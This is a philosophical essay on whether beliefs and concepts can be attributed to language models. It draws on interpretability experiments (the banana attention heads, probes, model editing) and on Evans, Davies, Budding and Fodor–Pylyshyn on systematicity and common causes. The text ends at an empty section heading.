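# Attributing beliefs and concepts to AI systems whose internal states do not recur across contexts

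## The question, and what "the same internal state" can mean

When people say that someone has the concept of a banana, or believes that bananas are yellow, they usually suppose that she uses one concept or one belief on many occasions. She uses the same concept when she picks a banana out of a bowl and when she reads a recipe for banana bread, and the same belief when she paints a banana and when she corrects a child who calls it blue. Many people now talk this way about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. But researchers can partly trace how such a model arrives at an answer, and the traces cast doubt on this assumption, because what looks like one belief may depend on different mechanisms on different occasions. Whether this counts against attributing the belief depends partly on the mechanisms and partly on an older question in the philosophy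 of mind about what it is to have a concept or a belief.

### The banana case

The Decoder's news item *AI models don't have a unified "self"* relays remarks that Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, made in MIT Technology Review. According to the item, Anthropic discovered that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true, and that the two are not connected. Batson compared a model that contradicts itself to a book with pizza as the best food on page five and pasta on page 17, since nobody asks what the book really thinks.

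The published experiment closest to this description, from a paper Batson co-authored, is narrower. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No".

They had expected the model to first work out the colour of a banana and then match it against the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, they found two groups of attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. "Concordance heads" carried the relevant information when the colour fitted the fruit, and "discordance heads" carried it when the colour did not fit. Both groups respond to the combination of a colour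 with a banana. Banana and yellow together raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, and banana and red do the reverse.

The researchers then turned down an internal marker for yellow and turned up one for red, only at the input to these heads, and the answer to the question about yellow flipped to "No". Amplifying the output of a single head was enough to flip an answer, though the concordance heads needed more amplification to change "No" to "Yes" than the discordance heads needed to change "Yes" to "No". The researchers tentatively suggest that several checks must succeed before the model accepts a statement, while one clear mismatch can be enough to reject it. The same heads played a similar role in arithmetic, where the model accepted 18+5=23 and rejected 18+6=23, again with no clear sign that it had first worked out the sum.

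The experiment documents a difference between how the model accepts a true statement and how it rejects a false one. The popular version instead contrasts supplying the colour with judging the sentence, and the published evidence for that contrast is thin. Kamath and colleagues report no open question such as "What colour is a banana?", so readers cannot compare the two mechanisms from their results. They do take their findings, together with earlier work on open models, to support a general split between validating an answer and computing one, which makes the popular version a reasonable guess. The Decoder also claims, in its own prose and not in a quotation from Batson, that the mechanisms are unconnected. The experiment does not test this claim, and the two groups of heads that the researchers traced draw on overlapping information about bananas. Unlike Batson's book, the model did not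 contradict itself, since it gave the right answer both times.

Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and warn that their method can produce explanations that hold only for the prompt under study. Even so, the case shows how many different things "the same belief" might mean inside a system.

### What the two attributions claim

Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, on the standard gloss in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), and they matter for sorting things into kinds, for inference, for memory and for learning. To attribute the concept of a banana is therefore to claim something quite general: that the system can have a whole range of thoughts about bananas, true and false, and can bring them to bear on one another. A concept by itself is neither true nor false. (Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. Many take it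 to be a representation in the mind, and others an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw conclusions about them.)

To attribute a belief to a system is to claim that it takes something to be the case. Beliefs can be wrong, and they can combine to produce new ones. Someone who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben will tend to conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. The representational theory of mind, which the encyclopedia entry uses to set out the issue, explains this by treating each belief as an internal symbol whose causal role makes it a belief and not, say, a wish.

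Attributing a belief also means attributing the concepts that make it up. Someone who believes that bananas are yellow must have the concepts of banana and yellow, but someone could have both concepts and think that bananas are blue, or have no view. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw much the same distinction within language models. On their account, a model has something like a concept when one internal marker responds to many different descriptions of a thing, and it has something like factual knowledge when it has also learned which of those markers go together in the world. They grant that the line between what belongs to a concept and what is merely a fact about the thing may not be sharp.

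A finding about beliefs does not necessarily apply to concepts. In the banana experiment, the two answers mostly share features of the concept (markers for banana) and differ mostly in features of the belief (what happens once banana is paired with a colour).

### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

A language model is a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical weight, and training adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts text well. In ordinary use, the weights then stay the same from one conversation to the next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how a model processes text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers called a vector. The vector is generic at first, but the model revises it at each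 layer based on the surrounding text, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about a river than in a sentence about loans. The values the network computes along the way are called activations, and unlike the weights, they depend on the text being processed.

A vector of a thousand numbers specifies a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which has a good deal of evidence behind it but is not settled, models encode properties as directions in such spaces, and the farther a point lies along a direction, the more strongly the model registers that property. Researchers call these directions features. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages, to indirect descriptions and to pictures. When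 the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

To find out whether activations carry some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. A linear probe computes

score = **w** · **x** + *b*

where **x** is the activation vector, **w** is the direction that the probe has learned from labelled examples, and *b* is an offset. A positive score means that the property is present. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the information is there in a form that a straight cut through the space can pick out.

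That leaves open whether the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner say an activation pattern represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the information affects what the system goes on to do. Only an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal state, can test the second condition. Their example is grammatical number. A probe may recover from the activations that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural. To test whether the model relies on this information, researchers erase it and check whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb form. A 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues found that such erasure did impair agreement.

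### Four things that might recur

No event in a computer or a brain happens twice. If an internal state recurs, what recurs is a type, in the way that the word "chair" recurs on a page although each printing of it is a separate patch of ink. The hard part is to say what makes two internal states the same type. There are at least four candidates:

1. The system uses the same stored weights each time.
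2. The same pattern of activation reappears.
3. One decoding rule, such as a probe with **w** and *b* held fixed, reads the content correctly in every context.
4. One component causes all the relevant performances, so that altering it changes all of them in the way its supposed content predicts.

Saying that two answers come from the same weights is trivial if it means the weights of the whole network, since a model's answers about bananas and its answers about Bach both come from those. The claim is interesting only if it concerns a part of the weights, and then someone has to show which part makes the difference to the answers.

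Defining the same internal state as the same activation pattern has the opposite problem. Two different texts will hardly ever produce exactly the same pattern, because the vector for "banana" also comes to carry information about the surrounding text. If the patterns only have to be similar, the definition must specify in what respect.

A fixed decoding rule supplies one. Two vectors can differ in almost every number and still fall on the same side of the cut. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose work Millière and Buckner survey, make this one of their four conditions for a belief-like state, under the name of uniformity: the same method of decoding should work across different subjects. (The others are that the state should track the truth, that it should be logically consistent, and that the model should use it.)

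Whether the rule holds can depend on how researchers describe the content. Othello-GPT, a small model, learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from game transcripts alone. The first team to study it trained linear probes to tell black discs from white ones, and the probes did badly. A second team trained linear probes to tell the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, and these recovered the whole board almost perfectly. The two colours take turns, so a direction that always represents the discs of the player about to move represents black on one turn and white on the next. Someone looking only for colour would have concluded that no simple state recurred.

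A sufficiently elaborate rule may also find content in a system that has little or none. Beckmann and Queloz consider a climate model with no variable for jet streams. A classifier with the right background knowledge could recover the jet streams from the model's output, yet nobody would say that the model understands them. The interpreter always contributes something to a successful reading, but contributes less when the rule is simpler.

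The demand for a single cause is the strongest of the four, and the one that matters for what philosophers call the common cause requirement. This is the claim that having a concept requires one internal state that helps explain every performance in which the concept is used. The demand is also hard to test. In another experiment, on how the model completes a repeated name, Kamath and colleagues had to interfere with roughly 3–10% of the heads to stop the behaviour. They suspect that when one head is disabled, a later one compensates. If so, a component may contribute to a behaviour even when disabling it changes nothing.

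In the banana case, whether the internal state is the same depends on which sense is meant. The weights are trivially the same for both questions. The activation patterns partly overlap, since markers for banana feed both groups of heads, but a marker for "correct answer" is active only with yellow and one for false statements only with red. The researchers decoded the activations at each layer through one fixed set of features, so to that extent a single rule picks out "banana" in both contexts. They did not test any rule for decoding the belief that bananas are yellow.

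Whether the "Yes" and the "No" have the same cause depends on how one counts causes. Different attention heads carry the two answers, which suggests two causes. But the two groups of heads respond to the same pairs with opposite signs, so one could reasonably call them two halves of one comparison. The heads also turn up in sums, so they are not specific to bananas, and what recurs in them looks more like part of a method for checking statements than a belief about fruit.

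### Stored and active belief

A language model computes its activations from scratch for each new text. Someone might quickly conclude from this that nothing with content lasts from one occasion to the next, so there is nothing to recur.

This overlooks the weights. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a feature appears in activations but is encoded in the weights, which dispose parts of the network to become active given the right input. They explain fact storage the same way. In an idealised network, one unit stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, another stands for being in San Francisco, and a large weight on the connection between them stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. Whenever a text activates the first unit, the second activates too. In real models, the connection is between directions in activation space, and the weights that store it also store many other facts, but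 the connection still exists before anyone asks about the bridge.

People are similar in this respect. Someone who is asleep still believes that bananas are yellow. Her belief is stored, and it becomes active (philosophers say "occurrent") when she thinks about bananas or relies on their colour. The activity in her brain on Tuesday is not the activity that was there on Monday, but we don't conclude that she has lost one belief and gained another.

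The fact that the weights persist removes a bad argument against recurrence, but it does not show that any particular belief has a single stored basis. Beckmann and Queloz locate the recall of facts mainly in the layers that process each token separately, but attention heads also recall some information. A model could therefore store one fact in more than one place and use different copies for different tasks.

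Some beliefs may not be stored as separate items. In Daniel Dennett's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, although they have never considered the matter. If they believe this before anyone raises the question, it is hard to see the belief as a stored sentence. More likely, people work out the answer on the spot from other things they know, and a language model could do the same. Similarly, Othello-GPT's weights contain a way to work out the current position in a game from the moves so far, but not the position itself, which is available only as long as the record of the moves is. For information a model picks up during a conversation, the internal state that recurs has to be a pattern of activations, and a marker that means "true" early in the conversation may not mean it later.

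There are two answers to test. The first is that a system has a concept or a belief only if a single internal state recurs and helps to produce the relevant behaviour each time. For example, the same state would help to explain both how the system names the colour of a banana and why it agrees that bananas are yellow. The second is that a general skill is enough, even if it consists of subskills with separate mechanisms, as long as together they let the system do what anyone with the concept or the belief could do.

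## The argument that a concept needs one common internal cause

The argument that a concept requires a single recurring state starts from the observation that people can recombine the parts of their thoughts. Someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is bald can also think that John is bald and that Harry is happy. It would be hard to make sense of a person who could think the first two thoughts but not the other two.

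### The Generality Constraint

Gareth Evans, an Oxford philosopher, turned this observation into a condition on having thoughts at all. He called it the Generality Constraint in *The Varieties of Reference*, published posthumously in 1982. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. The constraint concerns which thoughts someone can entertain, whether or not she accepts them. Evans made an exception for subjects and predicates that do not fit together, so being unable to think that Tuesday is bald does not violate the constraint. He also regarded the constraint as an ideal that actual thinking only approximates.

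Philosophers disagree about how strong a condition of this kind should be. In *The generality of particular thought* (2010), Imogen Dickie considers the claim that anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think a reasonable range of other things about a, and to think of a reasonable range of other things that they are F. She objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that philosophers have used the constraint for different purposes, and that problems arise when they do not specify an interpretation. This matters here because someone might use the constraint just to describe the range of thoughts a person can have, or to make a claim about what explains that range, and only the second use bears directly on internal causes.

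The thought that John is happy has something in common with the thought that Harry is happy, and something else in common with the thought that John is sad. Evans preferred to explain this by saying that someone who has a structured thought exercises several distinct conceptual abilities together, whereas a believer in mental symbols would say that the thoughts contain a common part. On his view, someone who thinks that John is happy, and later that Harry is happy, exercises the same ability twice, which we call having the concept of happiness.

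### Does one ability mean one state?

If we say that a thinker exercises the same ability twice, it may seem to follow that the same thing inside her is at work both times.

But people count abilities by what they allow someone to do, so a single ability can involve mechanisms that work differently. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but work out 47 × 86 step by step. Remembering and calculating are different processes, yet we count both as exercises of one ability to multiply. So "the same ability exercised twice" doesn't by itself imply one underlying state. The argument needs a further premise about what makes two exercises belong to the same ability.

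Evans held that if someone's understanding of "John is happy" and "John is bald" is structured, the two must have a common explanation centred on a single state, her understanding of "John". One way to support this is to imagine that a person's thoughts about John had ten unrelated sources, one for each thing she could think about him. She would then have all ten only by luck, and could easily have had nine. According to the Generality Constraint, it isn't luck that she has all ten, and a single state that contributes to each thought would explain why she has them all.

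A shared history could also explain why the capacities occur together. If a school teaches every child to read and to swim, its pupils can do both, but nobody infers that a single internal state produces both abilities. Similarly, one learning process applied to one body of material could produce ten separate capacities that nearly always occur together. The two explanations predict different results if something later damages one of the capacities or the thinker has to learn something new. Evans had worked through these same cases a year earlier for a very small language.

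### A language of 100 sentences

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Evans imagines a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so the language has 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy".

Two theories can give the meanings of all these sentences. The first has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence, such as "*Fa* is true if and only if John is bald". The second has 21 axioms. Twenty cover the individual words ("*a* stands for John", "*F* is true of bald things"), and the last says that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of whatever its name stands for. Both theories give each sentence the same meaning, so no test of what a speaker takes a sentence to mean can favour one over the other.

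Evans argued that one of them might still be the right theory of a particular speaker. Speakers need not be able to state the axioms, so he said that they know them tacitly, and he explained this tacit knowledge in terms of dispositions. A speaker tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if she has a disposition of roughly the following kind:

Whenever she hears *a* combined with a predicate that she tacitly knows to mean "is so-and-so", she will take the sentence to be true if and only if John is so-and-so.

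By "disposition" he meant a single state of hers that figures in the causal explanation of her reactions to all ten sentences about John. Reacting to them in this regular way is not enough. As Wright (1986) describes the view, a satisfactory theory of meaning must therefore be sensitive to the causal structure of the physical states, presumably states of the nervous system, that constitute the speaker's dispositions.

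Two speakers can understand the same 100 sentences in the same way but differ internally. The first has a separate disposition for each sentence, while the second has 20 states, one for each word, and a way of combining them.

If an injury removes one of the first speaker's dispositions, say the one for *Fa*, she no longer understands "John is bald" but still understands everything else about John and everything else about baldness. If an injury removes the second speaker's state for *a*, she loses all ten sentences about John at once. (If it removes her states for both *a* and *F*, she loses 19, since one sentence contains both words.)

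They also learn differently. Suppose the language gains an eleventh name, *k*, for Ingrid. The first speaker has to learn ten new sentences one by one, and learning what *Fk* means doesn't help with *Gk*. The second speaker needs only one new state. Once she has learned from one sentence that *k* stands for Ingrid, she understands the other nine without having met them. In principle, she could learn the original language from ten sentences that each introduced a new name and a new predicate, provided she could tell which part of each sentence was the name.

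The first speaker satisfies the Generality Constraint only as long as her list is complete. If the list lacked *Fa*, she would understand "John is happy" and "Harry is bald" but not "John is bald", a gap that Evans thought impossible for a real thinker. This is a good reason to think the second speaker grasps something about the name *a* that the first does not.

One complication is that evidence from injury can mislead, because ten separate dispositions might sit side by side in the brain, where one stroke could destroy them all. A convincing test has to remove one state and leave its neighbours intact. Another complication is that Evans's example concerns the understanding of sentences, while the Generality Constraint concerns thought. A tourist may know from a phrasebook what a whole foreign sentence means without knowing which word does what. The thought she associates with the sentence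 is structured even though her grasp of the sentence is not. Evans held that thoughts must be structured in a way that sentences need not be. So the first speaker might have the concept of John and lack only a structured grasp of the name *a*. To reach a conclusion about concepts, one has to imagine the same difference in the states with which a speaker thinks.

### A speaker with two sets of states

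Evans compared only these two speakers, but his example can be extended to a third, who has two states for every word. She uses one set of 20 states to answer questions such as "Who is bald?" and another set of 20 to judge whether statements such as "John is bald" are true. She combines the states differently in each set.

| | One state per sentence | One state per word | Two states per word |
|---|---|---|---|
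| Number of states | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| What she loses with one state | One sentence | Ten sentences | Ten sentences for one task, none for the other |
| What a new name requires | Ten new states | One new state | Two new states, one for each task |

As long as nothing goes wrong, nobody could tell her from the second speaker. She can answer questions about John and judge statements about him, even in combinations she has never met. But if she loses one of her states for *a*, she can no longer answer questions about John, though she can still correctly judge the statement that he is bald. If someone teaches her the name *k* only through questions and answers, she will not yet be able to judge statements about Ingrid. This weakness will never show if her teachers always practise both tasks together.

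She satisfies the Generality Constraint in both tasks, since in each she can combine every name with every predicate. The constraint covers the range of things someone can think about, and sets no requirement on the tasks in which they can think about them. Evans's argument from coincidence doesn't exclude her either, because within each task a single state explains why all ten thoughts about John come together.

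The third speaker's arrangement is also nearly as economical as the second's, which is clearer with a larger vocabulary than with 100 sentences. With 1,000 names and 1,000 predicates, the first speaker would need a million states, the second 2,000 and the third 4,000. People easily understand new sentences, which is strong evidence against the first arrangement but much weaker evidence for choosing between the other two.

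She resembles the language model in the popular version of the banana story, where one mechanism supplies the banana's colour and another checks a statement about it. A defender of the common cause requirement who denies that she has the concept of John needs an argument that one state must serve both tasks.

### Causal systematicity

The philosopher Martin Davies extended Evans's idea of a common causal explanation to any system whose inputs and outputs mean something, including the neural networks of the 1980s. When several of a system's transitions from input to output share a pattern, he asked whether they also share a cause, which his 1990 account describes as "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" (quoted in Budding 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). If there is one, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern.

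This gave Davies a notion of tacit knowledge that lies between merely conforming to a rule and consulting an explicit list of rules. A system conforms to a rule if it behaves as the rule describes, which is easy to do. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat, but it may also conform to the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat, and its successes so far don't determine which rule guides it. Tacit knowledge doesn't require an explicit list, but the causes inside the system must correspond to the rule.

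Davies defines causal systematicity relative to a pattern, and his definition leaves open which pattern goes with having a concept. The third speaker is causally systematic relative to the pattern of answering questions about John and relative to the pattern of judging statements about him, but not relative to a pattern that includes both. If the right pattern is "all uses of the concept of John", she fails the requirement, but one would first have to show that this is the right pattern.

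### Davies's argument from concepts to inner structure

Davies did have an argument that connects concepts with causal systematicity. He presented it in 1991 in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*. Its conclusion is the language of thought hypothesis, according to which thinking runs on internal states that have something like the structure of sentences. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's better-known argument for that hypothesis treats the regularities of thought as facts that a theory of the mind has to explain, but Davies started from our ordinary scheme of thoughts, concepts and inference. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

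1. Thinking involves concepts. To think that Bruce is a bachelor, one needs the concept of a bachelor.
2. Having a concept involves being committed to certain inferences because of their form. Someone with the concept of a bachelor is ready to move from "Bruce is a bachelor" to "Bruce is unmarried", and to do the same for anyone else she can think about.
3. If a thinker makes a whole family of inferences because of their form, the inferences must have a common cause that corresponds to the form. They must be causally systematic relative to that pattern.
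4. One mechanism can handle all these inferences only if the states that set it off have some property in common which it responds to. Davies calls this a syntactic property, meaning a physical property that goes with a certain meaning and determines what the state causes.
5. So the internal states that underlie thoughts must have syntactic structure, which is what the language of thought hypothesis claims.

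Davies then added that the neural networks connectionists use to model the mind, which are made of simple units, don't seem to have this structure. Budding illustrates Davies's reason with coffee. The surrounding words alter a network's pattern for "coffee", so its patterns for "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" need not share any one property. Without a shared property, nothing ensures that the same mechanism operates each time. According to *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, this creates an apparent tension between connectionism and our conception of ourselves as thinkers.

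The argument depends mostly on its third premise. A long enough list of separate dispositions could produce the same pattern of inferences as a single cause, so the pattern alone does not establish a common cause. Davies acknowledges this by distinguishing conformity from tacit knowledge. The premise therefore depends on the words "because of their form". Suppose someone infers "unmarried" from "bachelor" for Bruce, Nigel and everyone else, but through a separate disposition in each case. Then she is not drawing the inferences because of their form. She has many habits that happen to give the right answers, but no general grasp of what being a bachelor involves. That seems right, so the argument gives good reason to deny that anything like Evans's first speaker has the concept.

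The argument may beg the question. If "because of their form" just means "through one mechanism that responds to the form", then premise 3 is true by definition, and the dispute is over premise 2's claim that having a concept requires inferring in that sense. A critic could accept that people with the concept of a bachelor draw the inference in every case, recognise it as the same inference, and correct themselves when they miss one, but still deny that this takes one mechanism. Davies can reply that a reasoner responds to reasons of a general kind and that separate habits don't amount to this, but that only rules out a separate habit for every case.

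There are many possibilities between a single mechanism and a separate one for every case. A thinker might have two mechanisms, each of which responds to the form and handles any name she can think with. One might operate when she plans seating for a dinner party, and the other when she checks a questionnaire for consistency. Either would let her draw the inference about somebody she had met a minute ago. She would infer because of the form both times, in a perfectly good sense, but no single cause would explain both inferences. Premise 3 would exclude her only if it required the same form-sensitive mechanism for all the inferences, and the contrast with separate habits doesn't support that stronger claim.

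Whether a speaker meets the requirement also depends on which causes count and what counts as one cause. Suppose that Evans's first speaker keeps her 100 sentences on an internal list and searches it by the same procedure each time. The procedure is a common cause of her performances, since it helps to cause everything she understands, but it isn't the one Evans and Davies were after, because it has nothing in particular to do with John. The common cause has to match the pattern, so that changing it affects her understanding of the sentences about John but not those about Harry. Conversely, one could group the third speaker's two states for *a* together and call the pair one state. Ruling that out requires an account of what counts as a single component, which ordinary talk of concepts does not supply.

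### Can an argument from the armchair settle a fact about mechanism?

Fodor liked to argue with an imaginary Aunty, a conservative figure who would rather accept connectionism than believe in a language of thought. *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge* (Davies 2004) presents an argument for the language of thought that Aunty could make herself. She is "fundamentally a neo-Fregean", which roughly means that she distinguishes thoughts by their role in rational thinking. Her argument reaches a conclusion about how the brain works, but Davies describes it as "relatively non-empirical in character".

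This ought to make anyone suspicious, and Davies himself returned to the problem several times. In *Externalism, architecturalism, and epistemic warrant* (1998), he combines arguments of this kind with the common assumption that people have special authority about their own thoughts. Applied to his own argument, the reasoning goes as follows. I know, just by thinking it, that I am thinking that bananas are yellow. I know from philosophy that nobody can think this without internal states of a certain structure. So I can conclude, without examining my brain, that it has internal states of that structure. Yet it seems that only an examination of brains could establish this. *In the armchair, down and out* extends the worry to arguments that a thinker must have the right kind of history or belong to a community of speakers.

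One response is that the reasoning may be valid but not a way of finding anything out. A driver whose fuel gauge correctly reads full can't use that reading to conclude that the gauge is working, because she already relied on that when she trusted the reading. Davies himself proposed a response of this kind. If being a thinker depends on the right inner structure, then the premise that I am thinking already relies on my having it, so the argument cannot give me a first reason to believe that I do. This would save the claim that thinking requires a certain structure, but somebody would have to check whether that structure is present.

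Suppose neuroscientists discovered that humans, like the third speaker, use different states to answer questions about John and to judge statements about him. Hardly anyone would conclude that humans have no concept of John, because people are far more confident that they have concepts than they are of any philosophical premise about mechanisms. Most would instead conclude that having a concept doesn't require one common cause.

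*Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* discusses eliminativism, the view that if the brain lacks the required structure, our ordinary talk of beliefs and concepts is false. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defends ordinary psychology against this view. Unlike other defenders, she does not deny that ordinary psychology tries to describe the inner causes of behaviour. So one can think that beliefs and concepts are causes and still deny that the success of connectionism would show they don't exist.

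An evaluator can't start by assuming that a language model has authority about its own thoughts, because whether it has thoughts is part of the question. She also starts out less confident that a model has concepts than that a person does. These differences may lead her to require a common internal cause in models when she would never require one in people, which would be a double standard. If finding two mechanisms in a person would refute the requirement, then finding two in a model can't by itself show that the model lacks the concept.

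### Budding's proposal for language models

Budding turns Davies's condition into something researchers could test. She argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in his sense, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do. Her running example is a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might use one process for all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower and another for all those about the Brandenburg Gate. It has tacit knowledge of where the tower is only in the second case.

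Budding takes three conditions from Davies. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, which she thinks is easy to grant for text. The processing must be causally systematic, with common causes that match the patterns of meaning. And the inputs must have something in common that leads the network to process them in the same way. Davies thought networks fail this last condition, for the reason the coffee example illustrates, so Budding weakens it. In her version, inputs with similar meanings don't need to share an identical property, as long as the model places them close together in its vector space. She argues that language models do this starting with the embedding layer, which first turns words into vectors.

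The weaker condition suits language models better, but even a small difference between two vectors can lead a model to process them differently. In the banana experiment, changing one colour word shifted the main computation from one group of attention heads to another. Budding acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways, so her case depends on interventions.

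If a single cause produces everything the network says about the tower's location, then altering that cause should change the network's answer to every paraphrase, while its answers about the Brandenburg Gate should stay the same. In a network that has memorised its sentences, altering one memorised sentence should affect only that sentence. Researchers can therefore measure generalisation (how far a change carries over to sentences with the same meaning) and specificity (how far it leaves sentences about other things unchanged). A perfectly systematic network would score 100% on both.

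Budding's evidence comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a small part of a model's weights so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change generalised to most paraphrases and left most unrelated answers as they were. After a similar edit moved the tower to Berlin, the model's output described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. This is good evidence against pure memorisation, but not quite evidence of a concept, because the common cause in Budding's example corresponds to the fact that the tower is in Paris, while Evans's word-states correspond to something smaller that many facts have in common.

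A version of Evans's first speaker could pass Budding's test. If she had 100 states, one for each thing she can say, and each state handled any number of paraphrases, then altering the state for "John is bald" would change every way she says that John is bald, and nothing else. She would have a common cause for each fact, but still no single state for John. To find out whether a model has a common cause for the Eiffel Tower itself, researchers would need to intervene on a suspected tower state and see whether the model's answers about the tower's height, builder and location all change in the appropriate way. The study that Budding relies on hints at such a state, since it suggests that a thing's name acts as a key that prompts part of the network to recall the thing's properties.

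The third speaker raises the other difficulty, which is that paraphrases change the wording of a sentence but leave the task much the same, so a cause common to all of them may be only one of several that the model uses for the same fact. To find out whether one state is involved in every use of a fact, a researcher has to change that state while the model is doing one task and look for effects when it is doing another, such as judging a statement or planning a route.

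Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the full sense and whether it amounts to belief. People can usually use a belief in many different situations, while tacit knowledge may serve only one purpose, such as forming sentences, and whoever has it may lack the concepts needed to state it. She also doesn't require the common causes themselves to have a meaning that an observer could describe.

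Budding is also cautious about where the common causes are. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the editing study in 2023, they found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well as edits at the place where the fact seemed to be stored. So the method researchers used to locate the fact may miss some or all of its cause. Budding considers that a common cause may extend over several layers, and that different layers may serve the same function. She leaves the question of how such causes are represented to further research. Until it is answered, it is unclear whether two layers that can each supply the tower's location are two causes, like the third speaker's two states, or one cause spread across both layers.

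## The argument that beliefs are separate, reusable representations

Evans and Davies wrote about concepts, which are parts of thoughts. Many philosophers make a comparable claim about whole beliefs. They think the belief that bananas are yellow, for example, is a separate item inside the believer, which she uses repeatedly and could lose while keeping her other beliefs.

### What representationalism claims

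In examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Galileo believes that the earth moves, and Pia hopes for rain. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. Each has a content (what Galileo believes or Pia hopes) and an attitude towards that content. Representationalism explains both by what is inside the person. In its simplest form it says:

Someone believes that p if and only if she has an internal representation with the content that p that plays the causal role typical of belief.

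If Pia believes that it will rain, and does not merely hope so, her representation of rain leads her to take an umbrella and to infer that the washing will get wet. The representation may be stored or active. Many representationalists add that such representations have parts, as sentences have words. On this view, the part that stands for bananas in someone's belief that bananas are yellow also occurs in her belief that bananas grow in bunches and in her wish for a banana.

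So recurrence matters to the view in two ways: parts recur in different thoughts, and whole beliefs recur on different occasions. If we explain what someone did on Monday and on Tuesday by the same belief, a representationalist takes us to mean that the same inner item helped to cause both actions. But the definition requires only *a* representation with the right content, so someone with two representations of the same fact, each used for different tasks, would satisfy it. To rule this out, a representationalist needs a further argument. One well-known candidate appeals to how people who can think one thought can usually think related ones, and another to how we explain actions.

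### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) starts from much the same regularity as Evans's Generality Constraint, but treats it as a fact about minds that a theory has to explain. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this regularity with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who can understand this can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Nobody has what Fodor and Pylyshyn called a punctate mind, which could grasp one of these thoughts but not the other.

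Suppose that thinking works with symbols. The thought that Ann introduced Bill to Claire is then a formula such as *I*(*a*, *b*, *c*), where *I* stands for introducing and the other letters stand for the three people. A system that builds this formula by putting symbols into slots can also build *I*(*b*, *c*, *a*), which uses the same symbols and slots. It can also replace *a* with a variable to infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire, and the same step works whoever did the introducing. Thoughts would then come in families because they share parts, and inferences would come in families because they operate on those parts.

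A neural network need not work this way. It may have a pattern of activity for "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" with no part that stands for Ann, in which case it might have no pattern for the rearranged sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be made to behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits implement a program. But they argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the way the brain runs them.

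The argument is therefore about what explains systematic behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language of four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A speaker could store the sentences as a list, which is probably the most efficient way to store such a small language, and her behaviour would be perfectly systematic. But if all speakers had all four sentences, the list would not explain why no speaker had only three.

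The explanation also requires the parts to keep their meaning. If a symbol stood for Bill in one formula and for Claire in another, its presence in both would not explain how the two thoughts are related. Fodor and Pylyshyn say, in a passage quoted in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), that shared parts account for the relation only to the extent that their meaning does not depend on context.

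This is a good argument that thoughts share recurring parts, but a much weaker one that a whole belief must recur across tasks. The speaker from the discussion of Evans, who has two states for every word, could have two complete symbolic systems, one for answering questions and another for judging statements. Each system would be fully systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, but she would still store every belief twice.

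### Reusable parts without systematic thought

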